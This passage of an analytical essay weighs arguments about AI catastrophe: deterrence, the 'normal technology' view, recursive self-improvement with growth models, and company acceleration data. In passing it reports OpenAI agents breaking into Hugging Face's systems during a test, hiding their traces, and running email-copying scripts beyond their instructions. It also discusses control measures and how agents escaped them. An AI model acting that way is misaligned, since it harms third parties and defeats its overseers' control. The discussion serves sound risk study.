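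Mazarr fears that this uncertainty would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He argues that the proposal reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which worked because neither side could gain by striking first. Under the proposal, each side would stand ready to strike first. The proposal might even encourage racing, since a state that finished its superintelligence before it was attacked could presumably stop the attack.

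Defenders can answer that rivals will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not it is official policy, so it is better for both to know the rules. Mueller also offers some reassurance, noting that leaders usually avoid wars they know to be very risky and that deterrence between great powers has mostly worked for 80 years. But he considers small, deniable attacks harder to deter, and any of them could escalate.

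Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, avoid falling far behind, and make its data centres and essential services hard to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends resilience, without trying to win the race or limit its pace. Mueller points out that most measures for protecting data centres don't help anyone attack, so they ought to alarm rivals less than new missiles would. But if sabotage is what keeps a state from trying to dominate the world, a data centre that nobody can disable will alarm rivals too, which recreates the security dilemma.

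### Whether superintelligence would bring dominance

The case for racing and the case for preventive war both assume that superintelligence would bring military dominance. Fearon argues that it wouldn't, at least over a country with nuclear weapons. To dominate such a country, a state would need to destroy the country's nuclear forces in a single surprise attack or stop nearly every weapon that survived.

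The surprise attack would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If the attack had 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the whole plan would have only a 37% chance of working. The defender could make the attack harder by using decoys or moving weapons at random, since even a superintelligence can't predict a coin toss that it can't observe. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't fully protect the attacker, because the other side could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, perhaps hidden in shipments of drugs.

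Even if AGI made the United States or China many times richer, Fearon doubts that it could conquer the other. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to invade.

One reply is that a superintelligence might find some method that no human has thought of. Fearon answers that if we assume it could do anything the laws of physics permit, no policy can protect us. Racing wouldn't make sense in that case, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. This is a fair answer to unlimited speculation, but it doesn't rule out a single unexpected weapon. His argument is also less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. And he concedes that AI might make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, which could set off a costly nuclear arms race or make leaders more afraid of being attacked first in a crisis.

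Mazarr doubts dominance for another reason. He expects superintelligence to develop in many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, and thinks many discoveries will take years to test and manufacture. That would give a rival time to respond. This objection is weaker if AI can greatly speed up its own development, a possibility that a later chapter considers.

Restraint becomes easier when winning has less advantage over losing. In the worked example, suppose winning is worth 7 instead of 10 and losing 4 instead of 0. Even at the lowest risks in the table, 1% and 2%, racing alone is worth 5.93, slightly less than the 6 from joint restraint. These payoffs turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma without making the technology any safer.

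However, governments would act on this only if they believed it. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they expect AGI to do, so they could start a preventive war over a weapon that would never have worked. He advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its army. But AI companies influence these beliefs more than governments do, and the companies attract investment by promising that AGI will change everything.

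## The case that catastrophe is unlikely

Many sceptics doubt that AI will change the world as fast as the companies promoting it and the critics who fear it will destroy everything tend to expect. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They think AI is a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They present this as the median outcome they expect and don't put a probability on it.

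People can argue that catastrophe is unlikely without assuming that AI is weak, and those who have predicted its weakness have a poor record. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. An AI system did so in July 2025. Williams thinks a responsible sceptic should accept that AI is improving quickly and question how soon, and how drastically, the improvement will change everything else.

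### The delay between a method and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them) and adoption (people's decisions to use the products). In slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the large language model as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of an innovation. People who build simple apps with the editor are early adopters, and everyone else takes longer still to reorganise their work around it.

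Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their factories around production lines. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer, Yascha Mounk, remembers someone predicting in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers on a green field in 18 months, but nine years later California still has a housing crisis.

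Software is a more telling case, because no industry is closer to AI. In a 2026 note, Narayanan observes that many companies and teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software moderately faster and still need engineers, and it isn't clear that their customers are better off.

If this pattern holds elsewhere, people will have time to find AI's faults in unimportant jobs before they trust it with a power grid. Several arguments for catastrophe would then look much weaker, especially those that expect AI to remake the economy within a year or two.

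The best reply is that an attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt the technology. A hospital may need years to introduce an AI system safely, but a hacker can start using one immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor return to this problem in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They answer a writer who agrees that AI's economic effects so far look like those of a normal technology, but who thinks the dangers from hacking and biology still justify extraordinary measures. *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects at first wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies.

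Slow adoption also does little to prevent gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as they hand over more and more work to AI. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would hold even if this took thirty years rather than two.

A sudden jump in economic growth would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. As of May 2026, even the writer they were responding to saw no sign of such a jump.

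### Whether intelligence brings power

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They point out that people today have much the same brains as their ancestors but are vastly more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. They argue that AI is another such tool, so a rogue system would face people with AI of their own. They also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* disputes both predictions.

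DT Next's *AI hype* (August 2026) attacks the idea of general intelligence more directly. It argues that asking whether a language model or a person is more intelligent makes no sense, because no single scale ranks both. A language model has absorbed more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes, and it drafts contracts better than most people, but it has no body or needs and does nothing between prompts.

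This is a good objection to some of the language in the debate. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Nobody has defined a unit of smartness, so nobody could tell a system 1,000 times smarter than humans from one 50 times smarter.

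But the arguments for catastrophe don't depend on measuring intelligence in a single unit. An athlete who wins all ten events of a decathlon is the best in the field however the judges weight the events. Similarly, a system could be better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task even if nobody can combine its performance on those tasks into one number. It also wouldn't need unlimited ability, only enough skill at the tasks that bring power.

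DT Next adds that current models have no goals of their own and can't learn while running, since their weights are fixed. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards, but the agents in that incident sent each other tens of thousands of messages and files. A group of agents can accumulate knowledge in shared notes even if their weights stay fixed.

A single system that outperformed the leading specialists in almost all mental work would refute the claim that superintelligence is incoherent. No such system exists yet, though AI has gone further in some fields than many sceptics expected. Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others have verified the proof. A sceptic can fairly answer that proofs are unusually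 easy to check, and that a company or an army has no equivalent way to check whether a plan is right.

### Keeping people in the process

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge of AI by fairly ordinary means, such as auditing systems, monitoring them, and giving each one access only to what it needs for its job. They also expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work.

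Narayanan argues in his note that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task. People will still have to do the work between tasks, such as deciding what to do next, which is essential but hard to formalise. If a project takes 100 days, and 80 of them go on tasks that AI could do instantly, it would still take 20 days, with people involved throughout. Narayanan considers this bottleneck a good thing because it gives people chances to notice that something has gone wrong.

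It also gives their employer a reason to get rid of them. A rival might cut the 20 days to five by letting AI decide what to do next. People might also stay in the process without controlling it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* notes that Narayanan himself describes a future in which chief executives could leave most or all of the big decisions to AI. An executive who approves every recommendation because she can't judge them is not much of a safeguard.

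Narayanan says his view could fail if AI built its own successors in a closed loop that needed no people at any stage. In that case, he says, the balance between human and machine "can break". He thinks regulators should target that loop instead of limiting computing power. He was commenting on a chart of how much research Anthropic had automated, which still showed zero at the highest level of automation. He adds that even this level seems to mean full autonomy on a task, which is well short of AI building its own successor. Sceptics and people who worry about catastrophe therefore agree that such a loop would be very dangerous, but disagree about how close it is.

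### What the incidents of 2026 did to the argument

In July 2026 OpenAI failed to keep its agents under control by ordinary means. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish alignment, which means changing the model to make it less likely to do harm, from control, which means putting safeguards around it. They argue that control methods OpenAI already knew about would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that extra money would probably achieve more if spent on control than on alignment.

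In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that a person at OpenAI launched the test and that a physical firewall would have contained it. He thinks people can still shut AI off whenever they like, and that greed is the main reason they don't. DT Next also blames OpenAI's security and complains that talk of agents "going rogue" excuses its engineers.

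Narayanan and Kapoor also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while developers are still building and testing a model. They add that they underestimated how fast AI could improve in a single field, such as hacking, because its abilities are so uneven.

These are large concessions because the original essay relied on people using ordinary safeguards. A safeguard does little good if a leading AI company doesn't use it while testing its agents' ability to hack. A ministry or a hospital with fewer experts may well do worse.

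Proponents of the "continuity hypothesis" think it has held up better. It predicts that bad behaviour will come to light while it is still fairly harmless, which gives people a chance to respond. The agents were far from causing serious harm and hid their traces badly, and the public reacted fiercely.

One reason for doubt is that the public hears only about the agents that someone catches. According to Hindustan Times, the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. Agents that were better at hiding their activity might have gone undetected for much longer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the newspaper's summit in November that similar events could easily occur in financial markets. He asked how people could keep power for ever over entities far more powerful than themselves. A firewall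 that stops today's agents doesn't solve that problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that control will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in it.

They also say the test is whether the outcry changes how companies behave. There has been little time to find out. The email-copying scripts show that agents were still exceeding their instructions in the autumn, although OpenAI disclosed that episode within weeks. An agent doing enormous damage without any smaller incident first would be much stronger evidence against the continuity hypothesis, as would an agent that people tried to stop and couldn't. Neither has happened in any publicly known case.

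### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer making society more resilient to attacks over restricting access to powerful AI. In *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, they compare trying to build a model that can't be misused to trying to build a computer that can't be used for bad things. A model that writes a persuasive email can't detect whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster. A spam filter or a bank's security check can do more because it acts where the harm would occur. Restriction also leaves everyone dependent on a few suppliers, so a flaw in one company's model becomes a flaw in every product built on it.

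Their May 2026 essay also objects that extraordinary government intervention restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, limits the liberty of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government. The education writer Stephen Downes lists these objections, although he doesn't agree with the argument. The legal scholars' review site Jotwell points out that none of them is an argument against laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes or lost jobs.

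Whether resilience is enough depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. Suppose an attacker has to get past three independent defences, and each stops 90% of attempts. Only one attempt in 1,000 gets through. A bank can live with that rate of fraud. But if 1,000 people each try once to start a pandemic, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Better defences would lower this figure, as would keeping the most dangerous tools from most of those 1,000 people. So it seems unwise to rely on resilience alone against biological weapons. Waiting for a demonstrated harm is sensible when society can recover from it, as it can from a wave of fraud.

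Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. A plan that depends on well-funded defences is less safe than it looks if nobody funds them. Restriction faces a similar problem because it needs governments to agree on rules and enforce them.

### LeCun and the danger of central control

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is one of the most cited researchers in the field. He considers talk of existential risk ridiculous and describes AI as an amplifier of human intelligence, according to The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people fear domination by machines because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They said that evolution gave humans this drive and that there is no reason for AI to share it.

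People who worry about catastrophe reply that instrumental convergence doesn't assume any such drive. The agents in July had no evolutionary history, yet they broke into another company's computers to pass an exam.

LeCun's view of the main danger is harder to dismiss. He told the broadcaster TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because people will get nearly all their information through AI. If most people get their answers from assistants run by three companies, those companies can influence what voters believe about a war, an election, or the companies themselves. Some sceptics add that rules written to prevent an AI doomsday could favour the technology giants over smaller competitors, which would make centralized control more likely.

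People who fear catastrophe can accept almost all of this, since one of the catastrophes they describe is a small group using AI to seize power permanently. They disagree with LeCun about the remedy, because widely available models protect against a monopoly but also give dangerous capabilities to anyone who wants them. It would count heavily against LeCun's view if somebody killed large numbers of people with the help of an open-weight model, which no one is known to have done. It would support his view if a government or company used its control of AI to entrench itself.

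### Claims that nobody can test

In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, and the Nobel prize winner Geoffrey Hinton called the figure "not unreasonable". Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* replies that such numbers are guesses, and that the percentage sign makes them look like mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters and tracking orbits, but there are no past AI takeovers to count and no accepted theory for calculating the chance of one. The New York Times essay compares AI with nuclear fission. Physicists saw within months of discovering fission that it could produce a bomb, whereas AI researchers still disagree about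 which risks are real after a decade of debate.

The objection that the risk can't be quantified is sound when applied to numerical estimates. Carlsmith's result, for example, depends heavily on three disputed premises. But the objection applies equally to low estimates, so somebody who accepts it can't also know that the risk is negligible. Big Technology accepts that it would be unwise to dismiss the fears completely.

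Parts of the argument can be tested even though the final catastrophe can't. If power is useful for most goals, capable agents should sometimes acquire access or resources that nobody gave them while doing ordinary tasks, and they have now done so. If companies deploy far more capable agents for several years and such incidents become rarer without heavier safeguards, that should weaken the case for worry. The incidents so far have weakened some of the sceptics' charges. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compared a conference on the dangers of AGI to a church service for someone else's faith, with its "unshakable belief in imagined threats". Nine months later, one of those threats materialised on a small scale in a real break-in.

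### Whether the warnings crowd out present harms

Critics also argue that warnings of extinction take attention from people whom AI is already hurting. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* cites fake images of events that never happened and facial recognition that governments can use to track individuals. It argues that planning for the distant future is impractical because the unknowns multiply so quickly. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* (December 2025) describes a talk by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci on the same theme. When someone in the audience objected that everyone already knew about problems such as chatbot addiction, Tufekci answered that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction" instead.

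Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) accuses the AI industry of setting the terms of the debate. It argues that a warning that the product might kill everyone also advertises how powerful the product is. The linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists treat anyone inside the industry as an expert, whether enthusiastic or terrified, but group outside critics together as "sceptics".

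Bender's complaint seems fair, since knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an authority on wars or epidemics. The theory that the warnings are marketing is weaker. Big Technology points out that they have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as the AI companies are trying to grow and sell shares to the public, and says that if the warnings are marketing, they are a "massive failure". What Tufekci hears at conferences doesn't settle whether legislators would do more about facial recognition if nobody mentioned extinction. Outside audits and legal liability for what AI systems do would help with both kinds of harm.

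Experts who share a general unease about AI can still fear very different dangers. In a WIRED panel, summarised in November 2026 by Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, the biologist Steph Guerra named AI tools that could reduce the time and skill needed to make dangerous pathogens. Kapoor expects AI to give hackers a temporary advantage over defenders in the next few years. Yoshua Bengio, like LeCun, warned about concentrated power, but he concluded that developers of the most advanced systems should slow down. Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project was most concerned about workers. Most of the panel thought safeguards weren't keeping up with the technology.

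Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told WIRED that people often discuss extinction without measurable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment. As an example of such a danger, she fears that operators will put AI models into nuclear systems, where the models could cause catastrophic failures because they are too unreliable for the job. Her fear does not depend on superintelligence arriving soon.

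## Whether AI can speed up its own development

Narayanan's case for calm depends on people staying involved in improving AI. If AI did AI research by itself, decades of progress might arrive within a few years, and several of the arguments for catastrophe would become stronger. People alive at the time would have more influence over the future, as the hinge claim requires. Developers would have less time to correct a misaligned system before it helped build its successor. A country six months ahead might extend its lead until no rival could catch up, so winning a race would be worth more. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists automated research as a risk that could amplify others, including hacking and loss of control.

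### A model of the feedback loop

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design better machines than people can. "There would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion," he wrote. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that this argument assumes greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence doubles about every seven generations.

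This argument leaves out how long each generation takes to develop. If each one takes twice as long as the last, progress slows down even though every system is better than the one before. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reject Good's "unquestionably" because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

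A simple growth model shows what matters. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. If AI does the research, A grows at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^(1 + d),

where k is a constant. Each doubling then takes 2^(−d) times as long as the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues report that training a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, took 700 times less computing power by 2026. Training efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months. Suppose AI takes over the research and the first doubling still takes nine months.

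| d | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81% | 6 weeks | 3.5 years |
| 0 | 100% | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| −0.3 | 123% | 4.9 years | 23 years |

When d is 0.3, an endless series of doublings would take only about four years, or 5.3 times as long as the first doubling. Real software would reach some limit before then. But ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient, and a small change in d can change the time they take from less than four years to more than 20.

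Cunningham and colleagues call a positive d "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps getting faster without more staff or chips. AI companies more often talk about "recursive self-improvement". In a note about the paper, METR (2026) observes that some people use this phrase for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for AI that improves itself with no human help. A company can therefore truthfully report recursive self-improvement in the first sense even if d is negative.

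### What decides whether progress speeds up

Better software can do more research, which raises d, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements to find, which lowers d. If a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.8% to research output and makes the next 1% gain 0.5% harder to find, d is 0.3. If it adds only 0.2% to research output, d is −0.3.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the second effect is likely to be stronger. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and needs correspondingly strong evidence. One of his reasons for doubt is that ideas tend to get harder to find. For example, keeping up the usual pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that any step AI can't speed up will hold back the rest, that physics limits how far computers can improve,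 and that huge increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance.

This example is less damaging than it looks. While the number of researchers doubled about four times, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. If chips had been able to do the research, their growing numbers would have more than made up for the growing difficulty. So Thorstad has to show that ideas get harder to find quickly enough to outweigh this growth, not just that they get harder to find. His point about modest gains in performance has a similar answer, since software that runs twice as efficiently lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, even if none of them is any cleverer.

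Two 2025 reports for Forethought tried to estimate which effect is stronger. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked how many times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If the answer is above one, progress would accelerate once AI does the research. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later used a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. These are informed guesses, and the range of 0.4 to 3.6 allows for both explosive progress and progress that soon slows down.

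Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Twice as many AI researchers won't produce twice as many discoveries if they are all waiting to use the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, with final training runs taking the rest. Nobody knows how far clever researchers can make up for experiments they can't run. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out, but their results were inconclusive.

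New algorithms may also need bigger computers. There is evidence that past advances have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If that continues, better algorithms might achieve little until companies have built the data centres to exploit them. One possible reply is that researchers found algorithms that favour large runs because computers were growing, and would have found other kinds if computers had not grown.

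Automation could also cause a spurt of progress that then stops. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage ends up needing no computing power at all, training becomes only twice as efficient. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low apples on a tree. The robots save people a great deal of work at first, but people still have to pick the higher apples themselves.

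Revenue from better AI systems could keep the process going by paying for more chips, as in Karnofsky's feedback loop between resources and ideas. This loop is slower than one that relies only on software improvements, because power stations and chip factories take years to build.

### What the companies report

Anthropic has published an index of how much of its own research Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By Anthropic's count, Claude worked at AL3 or higher on more than 90% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. It worked at AL4 on 26%, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of the work at AL5.

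The Chinese news site ifeng describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model gave the ratings. Anthropic's product therefore both did the work and graded it. The index also doesn't measure speed. If checking an agent's work takes a researcher as long as doing it herself, the task can reach AL4 without getting done any sooner.

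On speed itself, Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own. But people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

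OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, estimates that between March and October the share of tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%) or writing the code that serves models to users (25%). These are the company's own estimates. "Intern" seems a generous description, since the agents still failed at about two-thirds of the longer tasks, but their success rate on those tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

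That is hard to reconcile with *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), in which the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The November figures don't refute him outright, because they come from a different measure, which relies on OpenAI's own classification of what its staff asked for and whether they got it.

Agents also write far more code. By Anthropic's count, its engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, has tried to work out what this implies for research. If half of an engineer's job is not coding, and each line of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, even instant coding could only double her output. An eightfold rise suggests either that the other work doesn't limit output so strictly or that much of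 the new code has little value. The second explanation is plausible. One reader replied to Kwa that his team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

A public competition offers a check that doesn't rely on company records. Enthusiasts have made 82 improvements that together make training a small language model 33 times as fast. METR estimates that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours. It then had six AI models try to improve on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend. The Decoder reports that agents have made only small contributions so far. That fits the apple-picking model, as people had already taken the easy gains.

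A September paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. As senior staff at AI companies, Pachocki and Clark know more than outsiders do, but they also have a stake in the answer.

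### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying confidential research, interviewing staff and looking at the scores of unreleased models. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, measured on the company's version of Epoch's capabilities index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

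METR's estimate is higher than the one in the system card for Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model. Globaia explains that this is mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic's September statement and METR's finding may therefore both have been reasonable, given the data behind each. The lower end of METR's interval is also well short of a doubling.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration in the progress of Anthropic's models. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's uncertain estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions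 to the most important stages of training without human help.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The evidence on bottlenecks matters most for predicting what happens next, and Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted that analysis too. He nevertheless extrapolates from one year of acceleration at one company to conclude that AI might be fully improving itself in less than a year.

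Anthropic seems to expect more acceleration. In its amended share prospectus, the company warns that AI-driven acceleration may be about to cross a threshold in its safety policy (described in Linford 2026, *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*). Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus, so this warning is weaker evidence than METR's measurements.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

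Progress can double in speed without d being positive. For example, Anthropic might have got one large boost from giving its researchers good agents, with progress then continuing at a new, steady pace. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent on coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and no share can keep growing like that for long. Conversely, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that an AI development process can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate.

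Cunningham and colleagues therefore try to measure the loop directly. They multiply three quantities: how much software improves when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when models get better, and how much better models get when software improves. The loop sustains itself if the product is more than one. From existing data they estimate the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, with capability measured on Epoch's index. If x is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index, the condition is

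1 × x × 6.5 > 1, or x > 0.15.

Each extra point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. By spring 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below the 15% needed. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, though they also expect the gain per point to be rising. In their note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

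METR's November report gives a newer figure. In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% a point, productivity doubles every five points, so on these numbers the latest step passed the threshold only if the new model scores less than five points above Mythos 5.

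But self-reports are a poor basis for such a calculation. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. Tools have improved greatly since, but people may be no better at judging how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Research also needs chips, so a researcher who works 12 times as fast doesn't produce 12 times as much progress. Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast.

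Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. AI improves most easily at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster or proving theorems. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in these abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one that transforms the economy. A narrow acceleration wouldn't produce the automated science that Karnofsky's argument depends on. It could still make hacking much more dangerous, because an agent can quickly check whether an attack on its own test machine has worked.

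### What measurement would settle it

The most useful number would be the gain in research output from each new generation of models. A company could measure it by randomly assigning its research teams either the newest model or the previous one, giving them equal staff and computing power, and comparing how much they improved training efficiency. If the newest model scored three points higher, its teams would need to be about 52% more productive to reach the threshold of 15% per point. The company would need to repeat the trial with each new model, because the gain per point may rise as AI takes over more of the work or fall as bottlenecks appear.

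Estimating the threshold itself requires better data. If software improves only half as much for a given increase in research effort as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the threshold rises to about 31% a point. They want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. As a cheaper substitute for some of the experiments, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

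Companies might object that running such trials would slow them down and that publishing the details would help competitors. They could meet the second objection by letting an outside evaluator run the trials and publish only the gain per point and its margin of error. The public could then learn whether AI was speeding up its own development, without competitors learning how to copy that progress.

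## Whether companies and states can hold back

If AI is speeding up its own development, slowing down matters more, but anyone who slows down alone also loses more. The unilateralist's curse and the security dilemma both imply that restraint will fail, since one company or government that carries on can undo everyone else's caution. During 2026 companies and governments made enough promises to test this. A promise is evidence that restraint can work only if keeping it means giving up something a rival could gain, and it reassures the rival only if outsiders can check that it is being kept.

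### What the companies gave up

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell short. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The models of racing predict that any company without a comfortable lead would do this. The new policy is public, but outsiders can't easily judge how big a lead Anthropic thinks it has.

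In July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The letter therefore didn't commit anyone to slowing down, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which endorsed it.

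The signers wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but it could equally be a trust dilemma, in which each company would stop if it were confident that the others had. No AI company has been confident of that, so it is unclear which dilemma they face.

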